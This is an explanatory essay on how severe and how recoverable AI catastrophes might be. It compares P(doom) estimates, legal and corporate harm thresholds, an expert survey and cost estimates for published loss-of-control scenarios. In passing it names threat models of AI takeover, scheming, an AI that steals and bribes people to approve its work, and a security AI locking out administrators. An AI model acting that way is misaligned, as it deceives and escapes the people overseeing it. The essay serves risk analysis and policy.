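# Estimating how severe and how recoverable an AI catastrophe would be

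## Why the probability of a catastrophe is only part of the risk

The risk from an event depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. For the largest disasters, it also matters whether survivors could restore what they lost. Public debate about catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly been about how likely they are.

Suppose forecasters give each of two events a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years. In the first, an AI system disables a national power grid for a month. Factories close, food spoils, some hospital patients die, and the outage costs tens of billions of dollars. Engineers then restart the grid, and the country returns to roughly what it was. In the second, AI systems take over the work of government, and no electorate, court or parliament ever gets it back. This could happen without anyone dying or shops closing. A list of AI risks sorted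 by probability would rank the two events equally, even though the country recovers only from the first.

Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, measured in a unit such as deaths or dollars. Laws and AI companies' safety policies set their own thresholds in both units. Recoverability is the chance that people can restore what they lost after a catastrophe, along with the time this would take. Persistence is how hard it is to stop a harmful process once it has begun, which is different from how hard it is to repair the damage. A computer worm may take months to remove but do only damage that technicians can fix in a week, while an explosion is over in a second but may destroy something that nobody can rebuild. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a research question from a Singapore conference on AI, lists severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability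 as separate points of disagreement.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

A global catastrophe seriously damages human wellbeing worldwide, whether or not people recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed perhaps 3% to 6% of the world's population, is close to a paradigm case, and the world recovered from it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

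Existential catastrophe is hard to define. Greaves (2023) tries four approaches in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds difficulties with all of them. Defining it as human extinction fails because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, and because it would be no loss if our descendants evolved into a new species. A revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This still omits cases that worry researchers about as much: a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level for good, or a world dictatorship that advanced technology makes permanent.

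Another approach counts any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The trouble is that nobody living through the event can be sure whether it qualifies. A dictatorship that looks unshakeable may fall after twenty years, and then it never was an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore leans towards expected value, which is the average value of all the futures that might follow, each weighted by its probability. On this approach an event C is an existential catastrophe if

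E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and would accept 50%. In words, the event has to cost nearly as much as extinction would.

The phrase "given C" also needs careful interpretation. In a case that Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*, an AI-backed dictatorship is permanent from the start, but only its inner circle knows this, and a resistance movement still has hope. (Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values that people inside it can no longer change.) If "given C" means ordinary updating on evidence, then an existential catastrophe occurs when the public learns the truth, because the news removes most of the expected value. Greaves would rather count the takeover as the catastrophe, and so reads "given C" causally, since learning of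 the lock-in does not bring it about. The case matters for estimating recoverability because a society could be past recovery while its best evidence still suggested that it could recover.

Most writers define existential catastrophe in terms of potential rather than expected value. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and Nick Bostrom's earlier definition is similar. But if potential means the best future that remains possible, almost nothing destroys it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense is intact. Yet if life under the regime is worth no more than extinction, and an overthrow would restore everything, 99% of the expected value is gone. Greaves concludes that potential, when defined precisely and sensibly, amounts to expected value.

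Another choice is whether a catastrophe must be permanent to count. A sadist who created and tortured an astronomical number of people could reduce expected value as much as extinction does, even if life then returned to normal. Greaves notes that requiring permanence would exclude this unrealistic case and keep attention on realistic ones. For estimation, it makes sense to keep the requirement and attach a probability to it. The dictatorship with a narrow way out then has a 99% chance of no recovery, and nobody has to decide whether it is "really" permanent.

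### Separating likelihood from harm

Two formulas keep apart what "a 1% risk" runs together:

expected loss = P(event) × average severity given the event

P(permanent loss) = P(event) × P(no recovery given the event)

Neither assumes that the two factors on the right are independent, because the second is already conditional on the event.

Invented numbers can help compare the outage with the takeover. The outage has a 1% chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that it costs $50 billion and a 10% chance that the failure spreads abroad and costs $1 trillion. The average severity is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $145 billion, and the expected loss is 1% of that, or $1.45 billion. If one such outage in 10,000 starts a decline from which people never recover, the probability of permanent loss is one in a million.

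The takeover also has a 1% chance of happening. It would cause $20 billion in business disruption, for an expected loss of $200 million. If the takeover isn't necessarily permanent, and people have a 10% chance of ever regaining self-government, the probability of permanent loss is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. The outage is about seven times the bigger risk in expected dollar losses, while the takeover is 9,000 times the bigger risk in the probability of permanent loss. Both rankings are correct. The dollar figures don't include the value of self-government, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to assign it a dollar value.

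In this example, halving the chance of either event would also halve both of its results. Spare transformers and trained repair crews would reduce the harm from an outage without making one less likely. The one outage in ten that spreads accounts for $100 billion of the $145 billion average loss, so an estimate based on the typical outage would miss most of the expected loss.

### What "P(doom)" measures

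The best-known figure in the AI debate is "P(doom)", which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existentially catastrophic outcome. The paper adds that there is no standard method for calculating it. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) collected estimates including about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and called any such estimate a wild guess.

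Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer something more orderly. They ask how humanity could survive over the next few thousand years and find four ways. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). Failing those, the goals of powerful AI systems might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Doom requires all four to fail. The calculation takes the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four together. Cappelen and colleagues run it for several imaginary forecasters:

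| Chance that the layer works, if earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

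The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer. Because these differences multiply, they differ by a factor of 6,561 on P(doom). Cappelen and colleagues are firmer about the low estimates. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity and wants to keep P(doom) under 5% must believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues think this is a lot to believe, and regard the strong optimist's estimates as untenable.

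The model's inputs are all chances that something prevents doom, and they don't include the chance that a catastrophe begins and people recover from it. Recovery could be added as a fifth layer, because Cappelen and colleagues allow that there may be other survival stories. If that layer worked half the time, it would halve every figure in the bottom row.

The probability of doom depends on how severe an outcome must be to count as doom. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of freedom in private life. The takeover described above might therefore not count as doom under their definition, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes permanent disempowerment among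 the usual meanings of the term. Cappelen and colleagues say that a stricter definition lowers the probability of doom, but people who quote a P(doom) in public seldom say which definition they mean.

The omission causes confusion. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction. These are different forecasts, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI. He said there was "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop people living normally, because they were dead,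 enslaved or suffering collateral damage. Collateral damage could mean a month without electricity. Christiano was more exact about the kind of harm, though not about its probability, when he joined the board in September and warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

In surveys, the probability that experts give for an AI catastrophe depends heavily on how severe the event has to be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the medians for 2050 were 1% if AI progresses slowly and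 5% if it progresses rapidly. A newspaper could therefore report either 62% or 1% as the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by mid-century.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) say that earlier surveys mostly rated AI as a whole. They cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. They instead had 272 experts judge the severity and probability of 24 separate AI risks. Rating severity brought a new difficulty, because the top grade on their scale covers both more than a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in, and they concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

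### Why probability came first

It was reasonable to start with probability, because the severity of an event doesn't matter if the event cannot happen. Many critics have said that an AI catastrophe cannot happen, and some still do. For example, in *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the arguments "sci-fi". This dispute shaped the research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed about how much risk AI poses to humanity in the next century.

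Severity also seems settled when the catastrophe is extinction, because everyone dies and only the probability is left to argue about. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, observes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is a thousandth of the people now alive. There is no such ready figure for the severity of a takeover, or of a collapse with survivors.

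In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin serious conversations about AI. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought hard about whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. An accurate P(doom) could similarly leave a government with no idea whether to buy vaccines or spare electrical transformers. Harford sees more use in forecasts at several levels of loss, partly because the smaller losses are observable and may provide evidence about the larger ones.

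### The main threats

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a particular harm, from first cause to final damage. Five matter most here. In an AI-assisted pandemic, people use AI to make and release a pathogen that they could not have produced without it. In an AI-enabled cyberattack on infrastructure, human attackers or an AI system acting on its own disable networks such as electricity, water or communications. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system, and some definitions add that there is no clear way to regain control. In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take over one or more states without needing the cooperation of the soldiers and officials on whom earlier rulers depended. Gradual loss of human influence happens as people hand one decision after another to AI systems until they cannot take them back.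 This may happen without any event that could be dated or given a P(event), so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds a separate term for permanent losses that occur without a distinct catastrophe.

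## The scales on which AI harm is measured

Legislators, companies and researchers have not agreed on the common measure of harm needed to compare these threats. They use different thresholds for "severe" or "catastrophic" AI harm, ranging from about 50 deaths to about 800 million.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its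 developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Some of the threats described above fall outside this definition, however much harm they do. The definition requires a single incident, which excludes gradual loss of human influence. The cyberattack clause does not apply if hackers closely direct a model that helps them shut down a power grid, because the model was under human oversight. Lawful federal government activity is exempt, which could matter in a seizure of power. Even a month-long blackout might not qualify, because much of its cost would be lost output, and it is unclear how much of that would count as loss of property. A fall in a company's share price does not count, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

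New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first set a different threshold for "critical harm", 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this with California's definition, almost word for word. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's alert.

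OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention. The threshold helps determine which capabilities the company tracks, but decisions about a particular model depend on what it can do rather than on an estimate of deaths or economic damage. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI may change its definitions, since it was rewriting the framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after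 the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI also has a second, lower threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. An incident that killed 60 people would pass this threshold but fall far short of "severe harm" in the company's other document. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

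The table below adds three thresholds from research: the top grade in Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about an AI-driven event by 2050, and the death toll that participants in a forecasting tournament considered.

| Threshold | Deaths or injuries | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
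| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | About $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
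| Forecasting Research Institute question | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Forecasting tournament | 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity | None | – |

### Dollars per death

The last column divides the money threshold by the number of deaths. The figure for OpenAI's "severe harm" is based on 2,000 deaths for "thousands" and $200 billion for "hundreds of billions". Other readings would give figures from about $20 million to $450 million per death.

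The two thresholds in each pair are alternatives, and an event that reaches either one qualifies, so the ratio between them is not a value that anyone placed on a life. New York's amendment, for example, cut the number of deaths from 100 to 50 and left the $1 billion unchanged. This raised the implied figure from $10 million to $20 million per death, though legislators presumably did not decide that a life was worth twice as much.

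The figures in the last column range from $100,000 to $2 billion, a factor of 20,000. They would be similar if the scales measured the same thing and differed only in their thresholds. Because they differ so much, two scales can rank the same events in opposite orders.

Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic kills 60,000 people and does $5 billion of damage, while a cyberattack kills 40 people and does $150 billion of damage. Under OpenAI's definition, the epidemic is a severe harm, but the cyberattack causes too few deaths and too little damage to qualify. On the survey's scale, the cyberattack is catastrophic and the epidemic is one grade lower. Both events are large enough to meet the thresholds in the two state laws, provided that the damage is to property, and both fall far below the tournament's threshold. No fixed factor converts one of these scales into another, so the estimated probability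 of crossing one threshold cannot be used as the probability of crossing another.

The scales also measure different kinds of loss. State law refers to property, OpenAI's "severe harm" to economic damage, and the survey to direct financial loss, with a separate category for property. It also matters whether damage is counted per year or per incident. Saeri and colleagues note that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which is ten times the statutory amount, but the laws require the damage to come from a single incident.

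### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to compare AI risks on one severity scale, at least among those that published results for each risk. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

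For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the scale, which defines each level for ten types of harm. Four of them are in this table:

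| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most minor and reversible |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Mostly or partly reversible |
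| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Long-term effects, up to whole ecosystems |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Ecosystem collapse, irreversible habitat damage |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Continental devastation, up to global collapse |

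If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were told to use the highest level that any one type reached. An outcome could therefore be rated "catastrophic" even if nobody died.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average level (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
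|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that people deliberately cause with AI. The categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

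Mitigation lowered the average level of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The panel still gave a 12% chance of catastrophe to environmental harm and 11% to inequality and unemployment, in addition to the three risks in the table that remain above 10%. No risk fell below 5%. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities could mean that experts think this risk is relatively easy to reduce, or that high estimates have more room to fall. The survey results fit either explanation. The survey also did not describe the mitigations, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

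The panel never estimated the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring it from the results. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks are not independent, and an AI race could contribute to several of them at once. If the same few scenarios accounted for all the catastrophes, the total could be little more than the 21.5% for the largest risk.

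The risks that most concerned the panel did not always match those rated most severe. Every panelist, whatever their expertise, picked their top three concerns from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest average severity, was not among these five. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but only 20th for severity. Experts might worry about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. Their choices also included risks they knew less about, and vivid risks may have attracted more votes.

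### What a 21.5% chance of catastrophe means

The survey's average levels are closer to an expected loss than to severity, meaning the harm done if an event happens. An expert who thought a disaster would be terrible but unlikely would put most of the 100 points on the lower levels, so the average would be low. The steps of the scale are also very uneven. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm, while another is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic. Both average 3 out of 5, but if the harm is measured in deaths, the first kills at most 99 people and the second kills more than 500,000 on average. Differences of a few hundredths of a point between risks at the top of the ranking are therefore not worth interpreting. The probabilities of catastrophe are more useful, provided one knows what the experts counted as a catastrophe.

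It is hard to establish that different types of harm at the same level are equally severe, because their thresholds rise at different rates. At the bottom of levels 3 and 4, the scale implies about $1 million per death. At the bottom of level 5 it implies $100,000, because level 4 spans a 10,000-fold range in deaths but only a hundredfold range in money. Level 4 also includes both an authoritarian takeover and a $100 million financial loss, which few people would consider equally bad. Saeri and colleagues say that fixing this would take a separate study to agree on a scale.

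Experts may also have concentrated on whichever definition was easiest to picture or count, and the financial one is a likely candidate. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but pilot tests showed that some risks already did more damage than that each year. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap between levels 4 and 5, where a $50 billion loss would fall. The revised threshold is still not far from current losses. The survey question covered harm over five years and did not specify a single event, so an expert who added up the losses would count a risk costing $10 billion a year as $50 billion, half the catastrophic threshold. By contrast, AI has caused nothing comparable to a million deaths. The 21.5% may therefore be mostly a forecast of large financial losses, though the published averages do not show how much of it is.

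Saeri and colleagues compare their results with the forecasting tournament, whose participants gave a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times higher, but the tournament required a death toll 800 times higher to count an event as a catastrophe. Someone who expects enormous losses from cybercrime and almost no chance of mass death could accept both estimates, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the panel's figure.

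The panel's probabilities may also be too high for other reasons. Its members specialized in AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasting, and some of them had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than skilled generalist forecasters do. The panel disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, which is the number people quote, and agreed fairly well about typical harm.

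### No grade for permanent harm

None of these scales distinguishes recoverable harm from permanent harm of the same size. The survey's top level for physical harm runs from just over a million deaths to the death of everyone, a range of about 8,000 to 1, so the 1918 influenza pandemic and human extinction would get the same grade.

Two of the survey's other categories partly measure recoverability. The survey grades environmental damage partly by whether it is reversible, but only up to level 4, which includes irreversible habitat damage. Level 5 depends on the size of the affected area. For democratic norms, level 5 includes authoritarian lock-in, but it also includes a global collapse of democracy, which later generations might reverse.

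Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one criterion for tracking a risk is that its harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Either condition is enough, so a sudden disaster that engineers can repair in a month meets the criterion, as does a permanent one. The criterion helps exclude slow, reversible harms but doesn't grade the remaining ones.

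Measured by money alone, the $50 billion power outage and the takeover that causes $20 billion in business disruption both fall in the gap between the survey's levels 4 and 5. The outage would meet OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" only if it killed thousands of people, and the takeover would not meet it. Under the survey's definition of democratic norms, the takeover could still be catastrophic if it became a lock-in, but it would then get the same grade as a $100 billion financial loss from which the economy fully recovered. To tell the two apart, a survey would need a separate question about the probability of no recovery.

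### When nobody defines "severe"

Many company policies do not give a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

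One criterion was whether a company states its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, as both a probability and a severity. All 12 companies scored below 25% on this criterion. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. OpenAI quantifies "severe harm", but its condition for releasing a highly capable model, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, sets no maximum probability.

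The scores rate what companies have written down, and a company could manage risk better or worse in practice than its document suggests. The wording still matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them, and argue that an explicit risk tolerance lets others see when a company relaxes its standards.

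Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case never defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which harms qualify. The six reviewers replied that society has not reached a consensus on this, and that in the meantime the developer must make clear what scale of harm its argument covers.

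The safety case's reviewers needed a definition of catastrophe to assess it, so they defined one as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Treating the loss and death thresholds as equivalent implies $1 million to $10 million per death, which differs from the ratios in the other scales. The definition also affected what the reviewers could conclude.

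DeepMind's argument assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers countered with two software failures that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Under OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, neither failure is severe, so neither contradicts DeepMind's premise.

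## Putting a cost on published loss-of-control scenarios

Researchers have described many ways people could lose control of AI systems, but they seldom say how much harm would follow. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that harm. They matched half of the scenarios they costed to existing estimates for similar events and made their own rough calculations for the other half. For a few of the figures, they used the cost of a past disaster, such as COVID-19. They call the results rough, but they explain each calculation in an appendix, so readers can check how much the results depend on each assumption.

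### Which scenarios they could cost

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explain how a disaster would come about, either as a story or as a detailed argument. They kept the 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control from policy documents. Two of those definitions require that there be no clear way to regain control. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios described an outcome specific enough for the team to estimate its economic impact.

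These 12 scenarios come from eight works, two of which supply half of them. Four scenarios end in human extinction. The other eight are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a military conflict, a theft, an economic breakdown, and a slow rise in anxiety among people who use an AI email assistant.

The final test favors disasters that resemble something economists have already studied. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment, in which people may survive but no longer decide their own future, because it was too uncertain for their method. But two of their four extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and thinks extinction is the most likely form this would take. Joseph Carlsmith, also a philosopher, describes extinction as one route to disempowerment.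 Stix and colleagues costed both scenarios as extinction, and their results include no cost for a takeover that leaves everyone alive.

### What each scenario would cost

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost (range) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals money and bribes people to approve its work | The scenario's own "billions of dollars" | $3 billion ($2–5 billion) |
| An AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs of a 1-point rise in the percentage of US adults with an anxiety disorder | $6.32 billion a year |
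| AI systems that run power grids cause long blackouts | 5–15% of EU and US electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion ($0.82–3.69 trillion) |
| A military AI system sets off clashes with China | Trade losses from a US–China conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion ($1–10 trillion) |
| A security AI locks administrators out of US infrastructure | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria | $13.3 trillion ($1.28–25.4 trillion) |
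| An AI system helps terrorists release pathogens worldwide | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion ($13.8–15 trillion) |
| Shutting down an automated economy brings decades of dislocation | Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| A superintelligent AI releases a highly lethal virus | Black Death, at $50,000 per death | $120 trillion ($100–140 trillion) |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of two valuations | $543.5 trillion ($487–600 trillion) |

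When an estimate is based on a past disaster, the choice of disaster makes a large difference. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of the infrastructure lockout by imagining that each of two past hurricanes had hit the whole United States as hard as it hit the places in its path. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, or 87% of the island's annual output, and the same share of US output is $25.4 trillion. The same calculation for Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012, gives $1.28 trillion. The published estimate of $13.3 trillion is the midpoint of the two, and Maria accounts for 95% of it. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by a factor of 20, would be $5.7 trillion.

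Both storms closed ports and disrupted hospitals and power supplies, as the AI system does in the scenario. But hurricanes also wreck buildings, so their costs may overstate the cost of a computer lockout. They may also understate it, because after a hurricane, repair crews and supplies can come from parts of the country that the storm missed.

The Great Depression estimate is almost certainly too low. World output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932, and 15% of today's $111.3 trillion is $16.7 trillion. That covers only the worst year of the slump, whereas the scenario describes decades of dislocation. If output stayed 15% lower for 20 years, the loss would total $334 trillion, more than half the figure for extinction. Stix and colleagues call their estimate extremely conservative and say that the conflict estimate omits the direct costs of fighting.

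The two pandemic estimates differ by a factor of eight, partly because they measure different things. The COVID-19 figure covers economic losses, while the other counts only deaths, valuing 2 to 2.8 billion of them at $50,000 each. At that price, $14.4 trillion would represent 288 million deaths, far more than COVID-19 caused. A full estimate would include both lost output and lost lives. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, cites research by Martin and Pindyck. They found that disasters can do much more harm than lost consumption suggests, especially once one also values the lives lost.

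### The price of extinction

The extinction figure averages two valuations. One is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would be lost. The other is $600 trillion, from *Catastrophe*, a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner. According to *The Big One*, a review of the book by Parson (2007), Posner doubled 6 billion deaths to account for future lives and valued each life at $50,000.

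The two valuations are close only by coincidence, since the first leaves out people and the second leaves out property. The $50,000 comes from a rule that Posner meant only for very unlikely events. Economists usually infer the value of a "statistical life" from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If someone would pay $5,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied value is $5 million. Posner accepted values of a few million dollars for rich countries, but cut them a hundredfold when the probability of death was below one in a million.

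The rule has an odd result: in Posner's figures, killing a quarter of humanity counts as five times as bad as killing all of it. He used $50,000 per life for an asteroid that kills everyone, which has an annual probability of about one in 100 million. For a smaller, more likely asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million per life and got a total of $3 quadrillion ($3,000 trillion). Parson finds none of Posner's three arguments for cutting the value per life persuasive. One was that people ignore tiny risks, but Parson replies that people tend to overestimate such risks when they are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded.

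Even by Posner's reasoning, the low value would apply to AI only if the probability of extinction were below one in a million, but the tournament forecast mentioned earlier was about 3% this century. Stix and colleagues also used $50,000 for their pandemic with at least 2 billion deaths, although Posner's figure for 1.5 billion deaths is 25 times their total.

According to Parson, using a conventional value of life would raise the estimated cost of extinction by a factor of 40 to 100, depending on how one treats differences in wealth between countries. For Posner's 12 billion lives, the cost would be $24 quadrillion at $2 million per life and $60 quadrillion at $5 million. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million per life, which would give $170 quadrillion.

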